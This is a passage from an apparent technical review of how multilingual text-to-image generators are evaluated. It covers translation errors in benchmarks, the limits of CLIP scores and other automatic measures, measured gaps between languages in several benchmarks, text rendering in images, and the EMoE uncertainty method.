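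Some of these were serious. The Japanese word used for "rock" meant rock music, the one for "ground" meant an electrical earth, and the Chinese word for "table" meant a spreadsheet table. The Spanish for "tent" was "tienda", which on its own usually means a shop. Others were matters of taste, such as a Chinese word for "father" that is closer to "daddy". Because the percentages include both kinds, they are upper limits on the errors that could spoil a result.

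Scoring images against the English original makes such a translation mistake look like a failure of the generator. A picture of a guitarist is a fair response to the Japanese word for rock music, but it will get a low score against "rock" meaning a stone. This makes the language gap look larger than it is.

Translation errors lower a generator's scores more when it handles the language well. Saxon and colleagues generated new images from the corrected words and compared the gain in image score with the improvement in the translation's meaning. For AltDiffusion, which has a multilingual text encoder, better translations led to better images in all three languages. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained mainly on English captions, they found no significant relation in Japanese or Chinese. They found the same pattern in German, Indonesian and Hebrew when they introduced artificial errors by randomly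 swapping in the words for other concepts. A benchmark with many bad translations therefore understates the difference between more multilingual generators and the others.

Isolated words are unusually hard to translate because nothing in the prompt indicates which sense is meant. Full sentences give translation software more context. Berry and colleagues ran short photo captions through Google's translation service without reporting a manual check. *PaMuk-Bench* used three systems to produce six machine translations of each prompt, starting from both English and a human-checked Romanian version, and accepted a translation only if at least three of the six were identical. Proficient speakers reviewed or rewrote the rest. Enough translations matched for 29% of the Italian and French prompts but only 9% of the Hindi ones, so an unchecked benchmark is likely to contain more errors in Hindi than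 in Italian. If so, part of its measured gap for Hindi would come from the translations.

Even correct translations of the same prompt vary. When three Romanian reviewers worked on the same 100 prompts, any two of them produced identical sentences only 42% of the time on average, although the meanings were nearly the same. Japanese has three common spellings of the word for cigarette, all pronounced alike, and a generator may respond well to one and badly to another. A benchmark with a single translation per prompt can't distinguish a generator that doesn't handle a concept from one that handles it under another spelling.

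### Word order, counting and shared encoders

CLIP is good at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues used captions in which someone had replaced one noun phrase, for example "motorcycle" with "bicycle". The CLIP score preferred the true caption 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (CLIP evidently separates the two vehicles better when it compares an image with a word than when it compares two images.)

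CLIP does much worse when an image has the right objects but the wrong number or arrangement of them. A test set called VALSE pairs each correct caption with one that contains an error, such as a wrong quantity, a wrong spatial relation or a mistake about who is doing what to whom. The original CLIP picked the correct caption in 64.0% of cases. The best multilingual version that Gomes and colleagues compared reached 67.6% in English, between 62.5% and 65.6% in eight other languages, and 58.4% in Korean. They then trained it further on multilingual captions and human ratings, which raised scores on the tests of counting, plurals and existence by 6 to 10%, but the average rose only to 69.7% in English and 60.6% in Korean.

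Researchers often say that CLIP treats a caption as a "bag of words", meaning that word order hardly matters. "A dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" contain the same words and get similar scores with the same picture. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the weakness to the comparison between images and texts rather than to the image or text vectors themselves.

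CLIP scores capture the complete loss of a subject much better than an error in number or relation. Suppose a generator picks up the nouns of a Finnish prompt but not its grammar, and draws three teddy bears lying beside a lawn instead of two sitting on it. The score will fall only slightly, since bears and grass are both present. When a language shares many nouns with English, the generator may get most of the objects right but miss how they relate, and the CLIP score will understate the gap with English.

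A more awkward problem arises when the generator and the scorer use the same text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, the version *PaMuk-Bench* uses to score its images. The encoder misrepresents the same things in the reference caption as in the prompt, so if the reference is the translated prompt, the error can cancel out completely. For example, if the Finnish prompt "home" (mould) leads the generator to draw a house, the scorer compares the house with the same misleading vector and gives a high score to a picture of the wrong thing. With "mould" as the reference, the score would correctly be low.

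An English reference caption prevents that failure but may still favour a generator that shares the scorer's encoder. *PaMuk-Bench* hints at this. With English prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 got a CLIP score of 27.1, ahead of the 26.3 of PixArt-Sigma, which uses only a T5 encoder. On HPSv3, which is trained to predict human preferences, PixArt-Sigma led by 11.3 to 6.0. A shared encoder would produce this reversal, but so might PixArt-Sigma's better-looking images, since people's preferences depend partly on looks. Any such bias matters less when comparing languages within one generator than when ranking generators.

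Researchers can guard against it by repeating the measurement with an unrelated model. For its comparisons between images, *SoS* replaced CLIP with DINO, an image encoder trained without text, and found the same patterns.

### Agreement with human judgement

For captions of photographs, the CLIP score matches human ratings better than most older measures. Hessel and colleagues compared it with 17,000 expert ratings on a scale from 1 ("caption is unrelated to the image") to 4 (a description without errors). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures put all items in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the orders are opposite. The CLIP score reached 0.512, against 0.449 for SPICE, a well-known measure that compares a caption with several human-written ones. Very roughly, a τ of 0.5 means that the score ranked two captions in the same order as the experts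 did in three out of four comparisons.

How often the CLIP score agrees with people depends on how different the captions are. In another of their tests, people chose between two captions for the same picture. When one caption was correct and the other wrong, the caption most people chose had the higher CLIP score 99.3% of the time. When both captions were correct and written by people, this fell to 56.5%, little better than chance. The score should therefore be reliable for measuring the gap between English and a language that a generator barely handles, where most images miss the subject. It is much less reliable for measuring the gap between English and Spanish on a good generator.

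Gomes and colleagues ran this kind of test in other languages. They machine-translated English captions that people had rated into nine languages, filtered out poor translations and assumed that each rating still applied to the translated caption. With the best multilingual CLIP, the Spearman correlation between scores and ratings, which also runs from −1 to 1, was 0.824 in English. It was slightly lower in every other language, down to 0.807 in Russian and 0.800 in Korean. In English, the multilingual model did almost as well as the best English-only version, which reached 0.831, and better than the original ViT-B/32, which reached only 0.769. Further training on human ratings raised the multilingual model's correlation to 0.841 in English and 0.831 in Korean.

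Those numbers are reassuring, but they cover only fairly well-resourced languages. The study classes Dutch and Korean as low-resource, though both have far more text online than Javanese or Amharic. The same model's results in Tamil and Swahili suggest that its scores would match people's judgments less well in those languages. Both studies also concern captions for real photographs. A generated image can have faults that no photograph has, such as a bear with five legs, and the CLIP score was not designed to detect them.

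*SoS* provides a rare check of CLIP against human judgment on images generated from prompts in many languages. Its prompts named a nationality or other cultural identity, for example "a German person", and the study tested whether the images showed that identity or one associated with the prompt's language. Three annotators, from China, Germany and India, looked at 450 images and chose the best description of each from five options. The researchers then used CLIP to score every image against two English captions, one for the identity in the prompt and one for the identity associated with its language, and took the higher-scoring caption as CLIP's answer. This answer matched the annotators' majority in 78.2% of cases overall and 76.3% without the English prompts.

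A multilingual CLIP did no better, at 75.9% without English. The captions were in English, so knowledge of other languages could hardly have helped. The remaining errors must come from how CLIP represents the images or the identities, or from the human labels. Those labels were uncertain, as the annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The *SoS* score, which compares images only with other images, reached 79.1% without English.

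Accuracy by language ranged from 100% for Spanish prompts and 96% for Chinese to 56% for Hindi and 49% for French. This order is not very reliable because the 450 images came from 50 groups. Each language had only three or four groups on average, so one difficult group could change its figure a great deal. The test also assessed the culture shown in an image, not how well the image matched a full description, so 78.2% is not a general accuracy rate for the CLIP score.

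Averaging over a thousand prompts largely cancels errors that make the score too high for some images and too low for others. But it doesn't remove a bias that affects every prompt in a language, such as one caused by inaccurate translation or a scorer that doesn't support Hindi, no matter how many images the researcher adds.

### Other automatic measures

Several measures are designed to predict which image people would prefer. ImageReward was trained on experts' rankings of images for about 8,900 prompts. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of users' choices between pairs of images, with 35,000 prompts and half a million images. HPSv2, a version of the Human Preference Score, is a CLIP model further trained on human preferences. All three use both the image and the prompt. Unlike the plain CLIP score, they can penalise distorted hands, muddy colours or a cluttered composition.

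A preference score combines alignment with visual appeal, so in a comparison between languages, an attractive image may hide part of a loss in alignment. The people whose choices trained these measures also mostly judged images made from English prompts, so the English caption remains the safer reference. *PaMuk-Bench* uses the English caption for all four of its measures: the CLIP score, PickScore and two versions of HPS.

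Aesthetic predictors rate the image without considering the prompt, so they can't detect a language gap in alignment, but they are useful alongside a measure that can. If the CLIP score falls while the aesthetic score stays steady, as in Berry and colleagues' Finnish test, this suggests lost meaning rather than a general failure of the generator.

Question-answering measures deal better with counting and relations. TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions and a second model to answer them from the image. For the teddy-bear prompt, the questions might be whether there are teddy bears, how many there are, whether they are sitting and whether they are on grass. A picture of three teddy bears sitting on grass would score three out of four, and the researcher could see that the number was wrong. Researchers can generate the questions from the English original and reuse them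 for every language, so the answering model never has to process Finnish. VQAScore is simpler. Its score is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. Both methods need far more computing than a cosine, and their accuracy is limited by that of the answering model.

In the newest measures, a large model that processes both images and text makes the whole judgement. VIEScore has such a model, for example OpenAI's GPT-4o, rate an image and explain the rating. UnifiedReward is a smaller open model built by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on human ratings and preferences.

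Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CULTURALFRAMES*, tested most of these approaches on whether an image fits the culture it is meant to show, which the CLIP score handles badly. They wrote 983 prompts about everyday customs in ten countries, such as "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", and generated 3,637 images with four models. Three people from the relevant country rated each image, considering both what the prompt mentioned and what anyone familiar with the custom would expect, such as a sacred fire and a priest at the Hindu wedding. A CLIP score can take the fire into account only if CLIP associates it with the prompt.

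All the automatic measures correlated only weakly with these ratings. For alignment with the prompt, including the unstated expectations, UnifiedReward had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 and VIEScore 0.30. The CLIP score did consistently worse. TIFA also did worse, perhaps because its questions cover only what the prompt mentions. The human raters' correlation with each other was only 0.38, so no measure could have scored very high. Correlations for image quality were weaker still, and DeQA, a model built to assess it, showed almost none.

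VIEScore's explanations overlapped little with the raters' reasons. Four language models rated the match at 2.19 out of 5 on average. When Nayak and colleagues replaced VIEScore's instructions with the guidelines they had written for people, the match rose to 2.37 and the correlation for alignment rose from 0.30 to 0.32. Training on human judgements made a larger difference. It raised the correlation for UnifiedReward's underlying model from 0.17 to 0.31, although the training examples did not focus on culture.

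## Measured gaps between languages

*PaMuk-Bench*, published in November 2026, scores four open image generators separately in seven languages. Its 10,200 English prompts include 10,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs captioned by people, and 200 prompts from DrawBench, a set designed to be difficult. Each prompt has a translation into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian, and proficient speakers wrote or checked 81% of the 61,200 translations.

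The reviewers had to keep the translations close to the English, even where a freer version would have sounded more natural. They replaced DrawBench's deliberate misspellings with similar typos in their own language. Where one word covered several English ones, as Romanian "stă" does for different postures, they could add a word such as "întins" (lying down) to clarify the meaning. The prompts therefore mean almost exactly the same thing in every language, though many real users would phrase their requests differently.

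### Seven languages on four open generators

The four generators use different text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one CLIP encoder, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has two CLIP encoders and T5, PixArt-Sigma has only T5, and Scale-RAE has the multilingual language model Qwen. Each generator produced one image for each of 2,080 test prompts in every language, without further training on the benchmark. The table gives the average CLIP score between the images and their English captions, on a 100-point scale.

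| Prompt language | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PixArt-Sigma | Scale-RAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.07 | 27.06 | 26.25 | 26.57 |
| French | 22.25 | 25.08 | 23.47 | 23.47 |
| Italian | 20.34 | 23.48 | 22.05 | 21.22 |
| Danish | 15.91 | 19.37 | 19.19 | 16.46 |
| Romanian | 15.39 | 18.97 | 17.74 | 17.61 |
| Arabic | 6.39 | 6.75 | 4.91 | 12.25 |
| Hindi | 5.75 | 7.35 | 6.22 | 11.36 |
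| Average without English | 14.33 | 16.83 | 15.60 | 17.06 |

(A summary elsewhere in the paper puts the English score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 26.57. That is exactly Scale-RAE's score, so it may be a copying error. The half-point difference is too small to matter for the comparison between languages.)

French scores closest to English on every generator, followed by Italian. Scores drop far more for Danish and Romanian, and most for Arabic and Hindi. PickScore and both versions of HPS give the same grouping as the CLIP score for all four generators.

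Arabic and Hindi prompts lost nearly all of the image-caption alignment that English prompts achieved on three of the generators. If an unrelated image and caption score about 5, roughly what PixArt-Sigma scored with Arabic prompts, then French prompts kept 78% to 91% of the English alignment, depending on the generator. Danish and Romanian prompts kept 47% to 67%. Hindi prompts kept 29% on Scale-RAE but only 3% to 11% on the others.

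Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 2024. Their English scores are practically identical, yet the newer model does better by about 3 points in French, Italian and Danish and by 3.6 in Romanian. In Arabic it gains only 0.4 and in Hindi 1.6. Two years of development and two additional encoders thus helped speakers of the European languages and did almost nothing for the other two. (The CLIP score may also understate the newer model's progress in English, since HPSv3 puts it well ahead, at 10.4 against 6.0.)

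Scale-RAE shows the opposite pattern. Its multilingual encoder gives it by far the best results in Arabic and Hindi, but in Danish it does little better than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its losses relative to English are spread more evenly across languages, although its Hindi score is still 15 points below its English score.

HPSv3, which also measures how attractive images are, ranks the generators differently. With Hindi prompts, PixArt-Sigma scores −3.5 and Scale-RAE −6.1, even though Scale-RAE's images match the captions much better. Scale-RAE also scores far lower in English, and its images are only 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 512 by 512 for PixArt-Sigma. PixArt-Sigma's Hindi images therefore probably score higher because they look better, not because they match the prompts.

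The choice of generator can matter more than the choice of language, at least for French. On HPSv3, French prompts on PixArt-Sigma score 8.9, higher than English prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Arabic prompts score between −5.7 and −7.6 on all four generators, so switching generators does not make up for the language.

### Why French does better than Danish

Shared vocabulary may help explain why French does better than Danish, even though Danish is more closely related to English. French shares many words with English, and these often name things that can be drawn. One prompt in the benchmark is "A muddy baby elephant walks in a fenced enclosure." The French version contains "bébé", "éléphant" and "enclos", all of which an encoder trained on English may partly recognise. The Danish version of a prompt about three baby sheep in a pen with hay is "Tre lam er i en fold med hø." An English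 reader might guess "lam", but "fold" is more likely to suggest a crease in cloth. These two prompts prove nothing about either language as a whole, and the gap may also reflect training data, since French has far more captioned pictures than Danish in collections such as LAION-5B.

Romanian is a Romance language like French and Italian, but it scores about as low as Danish. The low score is most surprising for PixArt-Sigma, which does worse with Romanian prompts than with Italian or Danish ones. The developers of its text encoder, T5, designed the vocabulary for Romanian but not for the other two languages. A suitable vocabulary evidently helps little if the encoder then learns almost entirely from English text.

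The Arabic and Hindi scores of PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 3.5 come from romanised prompts. Written Arabic usually omits short vowels, so a letter-by-letter conversion turns "kitab" (book) into something like "ktab", which few people would type. The scores therefore apply to an unusual form of Arabic and Hindi, but they probably don't exaggerate the gap for the original scripts. T5 would have received mostly unknown tokens from those scripts, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which did receive them, scored just as badly.

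All these results come from automatic measures on short prompts, typically about ten words long. Further training on the benchmark's own prompts narrowed the gap for every generator, so the scores describe the models as released rather than a fixed limit.

*On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduces another benchmark, LingT2I, which covers more languages, with 33,000 prompts in ten widely used ones. The paper reports "linguistic inequality" among them, so a language can be widely used and still get worse results. It also reports that the trade-offs between aspects of quality depend on the language.

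### English and Chinese on commercial systems

All four generators in *PaMuk-Bench* are open models, and three date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the leading commercial systems in 2026. The published tests of those systems mostly compare English with Chinese, and they find much smaller gaps.

*WeGenBench*, from Tencent, tested 15 open models or variants and three commercial systems: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It measured alignment using 1,000 prompts in each language. A language model turned each prompt into 2 to 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is present or has the right colour, and a model that processes images answered them. For a second measure, another model explained each image's faults and rated the image from 1 to 10. Rankings of 16 models by each measure agreed closely with people's rankings, with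 Spearman correlations of 0.87 for the questions and 0.91 for the ratings.

Every model followed Chinese prompts less well than English ones, by 0.4 to 5.0 points. However, the researchers collected the two sets of prompts separately, to reflect how people write in each language, instead of translating one set into the other. The English set has more short prompts, while the Chinese set has more descriptions of artistic style and of complicated interactions between people or objects. All the models did worse on long and complicated prompts, so the difference in content could account for some or all of the gap.

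The gap must be small for the best systems. GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 both passed 97% of the checks across English and Chinese combined. Each language supplied half of the prompts, so neither system can have scored much below 94% in Chinese, even if it was perfect in English. A test on which most systems score near the maximum can't show much difference between languages, and it may miss differences on harder requests.

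*UniGenBench++* (2025) finds no clear disadvantage for Chinese among the leading systems. An OpenAI model listed as GPT-4o-1.5 scored 95.4 out of 100 overall with long English prompts and 96.1 with long Chinese ones. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 94.2 in English and 95.4 in Chinese. These small gaps run in the opposite direction to the one in *WeGenBench*, which suggests that differences of this size depend on each benchmark's choice of prompts.

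The language can still change which of two similar systems comes out ahead. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), GPT Image 2 leads in all five areas of the test in both languages. Below it, GPT Image 1.5 beats Nano Banana 2.0 with English prompts, by 60.4 to 59.6, but trails it with Chinese ones. Alibaba's own Qwen Image 2.0 Pro ranks fourth for image quality with English prompts and only seventh with Chinese ones. A Chinese developer's model therefore does not necessarily have its best rank in Chinese. (A rank depends on the competitors too, and the model might have produced equally good images in both languages while the others improved or got worse.)

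Many commercial systems have a language model rewrite the user's prompt, usually to add detail, before they generate an image. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that these systems often rewrote prompts in English, whatever language the user had written in. OpenAI's GPT-Image, when used with the small language model GPT-5.4-nano, translated only some prompts and revised others in their original language.

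This rewriting helps explain the small gaps between English and Chinese. If the image generator receives English either way, the remaining gap depends mainly on how well the language model translates, and such models translate Chinese well. A test of a commercial system therefore measures the language model and the image generator together, and results in Ukrainian could improve or worsen when the company changes only the language model.

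### Less-resourced languages

English and Chinese both have enormous amounts of text and captioned pictures, so results for them can't show how GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana 2 would handle Swahili or Javanese. There is very little published evidence on how faithfully the leading commercial systems of 2026 follow prompts in such languages. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested Nano Banana 2 and five other models in several languages, submitting the prompts unchanged, but it studied which values the images express and did not measure how well they matched the prompts.

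A system that translates prompts into English may do well wherever its translation is good. This is plausible for Hindi, which current language models handle fairly well, and less so for languages with little text online. It remains a guess until someone runs parallel prompts through these systems and checks the images with human raters or a reliable measure. The results for open models don't settle the question, because most of the systems in *PaMuk-Bench* had to process Hindi with an encoder trained mainly on English.

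Some of the tools for such a test already exist. *NeoBabel* provides multilingual versions of two English benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, in six languages. GenEval separately tests whether a model can draw a single object, two objects, the right number of objects, the right colours, the right positions, and the right colour on each of several objects. Scores for each skill would show whether a system that does badly in a language fails to draw the objects or only gets their number and arrangement wrong.

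### Earlier studies

Reviriego and Merino-Gómez had already found a clear gap in 2022. They took five prompts from MS COCO, as *PaMuk-Bench* later did on a much larger scale, and had native speakers and an expert in Latin correct the translations. They chose Basque because it has no known relatives, and Latin because several widely used languages descend from it. Training on Spanish, one of those descendants, did not help the generators handle Latin prompts.

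The researchers showed all four of Midjourney's images for each prompt but only the best of four for DALL-E 2 and the best of nine for Craiyon. Showing only the best image makes the failures in Basque and Latin more convincing, because even the best attempt was poor. But it weakens the evidence from the good Spanish results, because a generator that got a Spanish prompt right once in nine attempts and an English one every time would look equally good in both languages.

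For HEIM (Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models), a large 2023 benchmark, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues translated English prompts into Chinese, Hindi and Spanish and had people rate how well the images matched. On a scale from 1 to 5, DALL-E 2 averaged 4.438 with English prompts and 2.640 points less, about 1.8, with Hindi ones, so most of the Hindi images had little to do with their prompts. The later *PaMuk-Bench*, which scored different models automatically, also found that the match between image and prompt can be almost completely lost in Hindi.

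CoCo-CroLa, also from 2023, tested single words instead of sentences. According to Saxon and colleagues, it scores each concept separately in each language. This can reveal individual gaps in a model's vocabulary, such as a language in which it can draw a dog but not a tent. But a high score doesn't show that the model could correctly illustrate a sentence about a dog in a tent. The translation errors described above also affected some of the concepts.

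In 2024, Mittal, Sudan and colleagues used a benchmark called IndicTTI to test two open models and two commercial systems in 30 Indian languages, and compared the results with English. Multilingual tests usually include Hindi as the only Indian language, but Hindi has more text and more digital tools than most of the others. Even a low score for Hindi may therefore overstate how well models handle Indian languages in general.

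*IMAGINE-E* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six image generators on a small number of prompts in several languages. Ideogram 2.0 and DALL-E 3 did well in English, Spanish and French. FLUX.1 did poorly with Chinese prompts, and FLUX.1, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 had trouble with Japanese. The researchers suggested that these models' text encoders support only English.

*IMAGINE-E* also shows how a combined score can hide such failures. Human raters gave FLUX.1 an average of 8.33 out of 10 on the multilingual task, the same as DALL-E 3. Each image received 0, 1 or 2 points for its looks, its realism, its safety and its match with the prompt, and the total was

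score = (looks + 2 × realism + safety + 2 × match) / 1.2.

An attractive, realistic and harmless image that ignored the prompt completely would still score 6.7, because the match with the prompt makes up only a third of the total. The published scores are also averages over all the languages. The written descriptions of what went wrong in each language are therefore more informative than the scores.

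### Text inside images

A request for a shop sign or a poster adds a separate difficulty because the image has to contain particular words in legible letters. Given a Chinese prompt about a bakery, a generator may draw a convincing bakery but fill the sign above the door with meaningless strokes. It may also render the sign perfectly but give the bakery the wrong colour.

Google's Imagen 4 Ultra is an extreme case in the Chinese results of *UniGenBench++*. With short prompts, it scored 93.5 for actions and 91.1 for the attributes of objects, such as their colour, so it evidently followed most of what the prompts asked for, but it scored only 7.2 for drawing text. Nano Banana Pro, also from Google, scored 95.7 for Chinese text, the same as for English text with short prompts. Image generators can therefore draw Chinese characters well, but a model's ability to do so depends on how its developers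 built and trained it.

Two open models, Z-Image from Alibaba and FLUX.2-dev from Black Forest Labs, scored almost the same overall with short Chinese prompts (81.7 and 81.4). With long Chinese prompts, Z-Image scored 88.6 for rendering text and FLUX.2-dev scored 43.2. Either model could be used for an illustration, but Z-Image would be the better choice for a poster with Chinese text.

Progress has been fast. In a January 2025 paper by Lei and colleagues, none of the six generators tested managed to produce posters with Chinese text. The best systems in *UniGenBench++* now score above 90.

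*WeGenBench* tested text with another 1,000 prompts per language. It compared the characters in the image with those that the prompt had asked for, and calculated precision (the share of the drawn characters that were correct) and recall (the share of the requested characters that appeared). The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a prompt asks for a sign that reads "OPEN" and the generator writes "OPEN LATE". All four requested letters are there, so recall is 1. Only four of the eight letters on the sign were requested, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The table compares F1 with the two alignment measures for five of the models, with both languages combined.

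| Model | Share of checks passed | Rating out of 10 | F1 for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.97 | 8.95 | 0.56 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.97 | 8.71 | 0.49 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.96 | 8.74 | 0.79 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.93 | 7.91 | 0.58 |
| GLM-Image | 0.86 | 6.23 | 0.78 |

GLM-Image, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the lowest share of passed checks of all 18 models and variants, yet only Seedream 4.5 beats it for text. GPT-Image-2 leads on alignment but is near the bottom for text. Nano Banana 2 has a recall of 0.82 but a precision of only 0.43, so it usually drew the requested characters but added many others. The text results therefore don't mean that it or GPT-Image-2 spells badly. *WeGenBench* attributes the extra characters to automatic rewriting of the prompt, which can introduce words that the user never asked for. Extra text would be a failure on a sign that needs exactly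 four letters, but additional shop names might be welcome in a realistic street scene.

Every model followed English prompts better than Chinese ones, but most drew Chinese text slightly better than English text. Again the prompts differ, and *WeGenBench* suggests that the Chinese strings were shorter and their layout simpler. The Chinese prompts asked for 2,200 pieces of text averaging about 10 characters each, and the English prompts asked for 1,273 averaging about 18. Longer pieces offer more opportunities for mistakes. The result is good evidence that a language's rank for text can differ from its rank for alignment, but weak evidence that Chinese is easier to draw.

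Some models are worse than others at rendering Chinese and English text in the same image. On prompts that required both, Seedream 4.5 scored 0.82 for text accuracy, while Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 0.41, often getting one language right and garbling or omitting the other. A later version, Qwen-Image-2512, scored 0.69.

Most benchmarks change the language of the prompt and the language of the requested text together, which makes a low score difficult to interpret. The generator may be unable to draw the characters, or it may be able to draw them but never receive them, because the system has translated the whole prompt into English, including the words meant to appear in the image. An English prompt that asks for a sign in Chinese would help distinguish these causes. If the sign comes out right, the generator can draw the characters, and the fault probably lies in how the system processes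 Chinese prompts.

Other scripts pose difficulties that neither English nor Chinese has. Arabic runs right to left, and most of its letters change shape depending on their position in a word. In Hindi, vowel signs attach to different sides of a consonant, and consonants can merge into new shapes. Automatic scoring is also harder because it depends on software that reads the text in the image. If that software reads Burmese poorly, a correct Burmese sign will get a low score, just as CLIP can give a good image a low score when the caption is in Hindi. LingT2I tests both text drawing and content in its ten languages, so researchers can compare the two in languages other than English and Chinese.

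## Disagreement inside the model as a sign of unfamiliar languages

A CLIP score requires a finished image and a suitable reference caption. Epistemic Mixture of Experts (EMoE), a method developed by Berry and colleagues, needs only the prompt. It compares how several versions of a generator respond to the prompt during the first denoising step, before the image exists. If the responses differ widely, the training data probably contained little like that prompt.

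### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The Finnish word "kuusi" means both "six" and "spruce", so even a fluent reader cannot tell from the word alone which to draw, and more training data would not resolve the ambiguity. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the prompt or the data themselves. "Nallekarhua" has one clear meaning, and a generator that draws it wrongly was trained on too few pictures with Finnish captions. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce.

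*Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong et al., 2024) illustrates the same distinction in English. The misspelling "fis" could mean "fish" or "fist", so the uncertainty is aleatoric. A model trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has not learned what the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida looks like, so a prompt naming him causes epistemic uncertainty.

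Comparing several models can help to distinguish unfamiliar words from ambiguous ones. Models trained on many examples of a word learn to respond to it in much the same way. If examples are scarce, each model's response depends on chance, such as the random numbers it started from or the few examples in its training data, so the models respond differently. An ambiguous but common word should cause less of this disagreement, because each model has learned the same range of possible pictures.

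Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, tested the link between disagreement and missing data by varying the amount of training data per category. Their method, DECU, used a generator that takes a category label, such as "bullfrog", instead of a prompt. They kept its denoiser fixed and trained five versions of the small component that turns the label into a vector, each from a different random start. For 700 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, every version learned from all of the roughly 1,300 images per category. For the other 300, split into three groups of 100, each version got only 100, 10 or 1 randomly chosen images per category.

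They measured the disagreement between the M = 5 versions as

U = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)],

where μᵢ is version i's prediction of the next, slightly less noisy state of the image. If all five predictions are the same, every exponential is 1 and U is 0. If they lie far apart, each prediction matches only itself, and U approaches ln 5, or about 1.61.

The average disagreement was lower for categories with more training images. Finished pictures from different versions were also more alike for these categories. Their structural similarity, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.51 for categories with all their images, 0.41 for those with 100, 0.37 for those with 10 and 0.36 for those with one, so it barely differed between the last two groups.

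This experiment quite closely resembles prompting Stable Diffusion in Finnish. The fixed denoiser could already draw all the categories, but the five versions lacked the link between a label and its content. Similarly, Stable Diffusion can draw a teddy bear but has had little chance to link "nallekarhua" to one.

### How EMoE works

Each of DECU's five versions took a week to train. EMoE needs no training because it uses a mixture of experts built from models others have published. Segmind's *Introducing SegMoE* describes software that merges several Stable Diffusion models into such a mixture. For some layers, the software keeps each model's version as a separate sub-network, called an expert. It keeps a single copy of the other layers. A gate normally picks a few experts for each input and blends their outputs.

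Of the four Stable Diffusion models that Berry and colleagues merged, one specialises in realistic photographs, one in anime, and two in fantasy and concept art. EMoE then processes a prompt as follows:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors as usual.
2. At the denoiser's first cross-attention layer, each expert processes these vectors with its own weights. An ordinary mixture would now blend the results, but EMoE keeps them apart and continues along four separate paths.
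3. All four paths start from the same random noise. At later layers with several experts, each path blends their outputs in the ordinary way.
4. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that compresses the noisy image, refines the compressed version in a "mid-block" and expands it again. EMoE records each path's output from the mid-block, which consists of 1,280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 numbers.
5. EMoE computes the variance of each of these numbers across the four paths and averages the 81,920 variances.

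If mᵢ is the mid-block vector of path i, m̄ the average of these vectors, M the number of paths and D the length of each vector, the uncertainty for a prompt y is

EU(y) = (1/(D·M)) Σᵢ ‖mᵢ − m̄‖².

The same quantity can be written as an average over pairs of paths:

EU(y) = (1/(2·D·M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖².

Suppose there are two experts, with the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 3). Their average is (2, 3), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it, so the first formula gives (1 + 1) / (2 × 2) = 0.5. The squared distance between the two vectors is 4. The double sum counts it twice, once in each direction, so the second formula also gives (4 + 4) / (2 × 2 × 4) = 0.5. The vectors differ only in their first number, so all the uncertainty comes from that number.

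The shared noise matters because a diffusion model's output depends on its starting noise as well as on the prompt. If each path used different noise, the variance would mix the experts' disagreement with random variation. However, Berry and colleagues used only one noise sample per prompt, so another sample could give the same prompt a somewhat different value.

The experts probably all receive the same encoded prompt, because the file list for Segmind's *SegMoE-SD-4x2-v0*, a published mixture of four Stable Diffusion models, has one tokeniser and one text encoder. EMoE would then measure how differently the experts in the denoiser respond to the encoded prompt, not whether the encoding is right. If the encoder encodes the Finnish word "home" (mould) as the English word, all four experts may steer the image towards a house, and EMoE would give the wrong picture a low uncertainty score.

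### Results within English

Berry and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of 40,000 English captions from MS COCO and divided the captions into four equal groups. They then generated and scored the images.

| English prompts | CLIP score | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest uncertainty | 31.58 | 5.763 | 0.292 |
| Second quarter | 31.55 | 5.744 | 0.290 |
| Third quarter | 31.41 | 5.733 | 0.273 |
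| Highest uncertainty | 31.22 | 5.682 | 0.266 |

All three measures fall as uncertainty rises. The trend is statistically clear, but with 40,000 prompts even a slight trend would be, and the CLIP score drops by only 0.36 points from the quarter of prompts with the lowest uncertainty to the quarter with the highest. The score also falls steadily with uncertainty, from 30.07 to 29.57, across 10,000 captions from CC3M, a collection of images and alt text from web pages.

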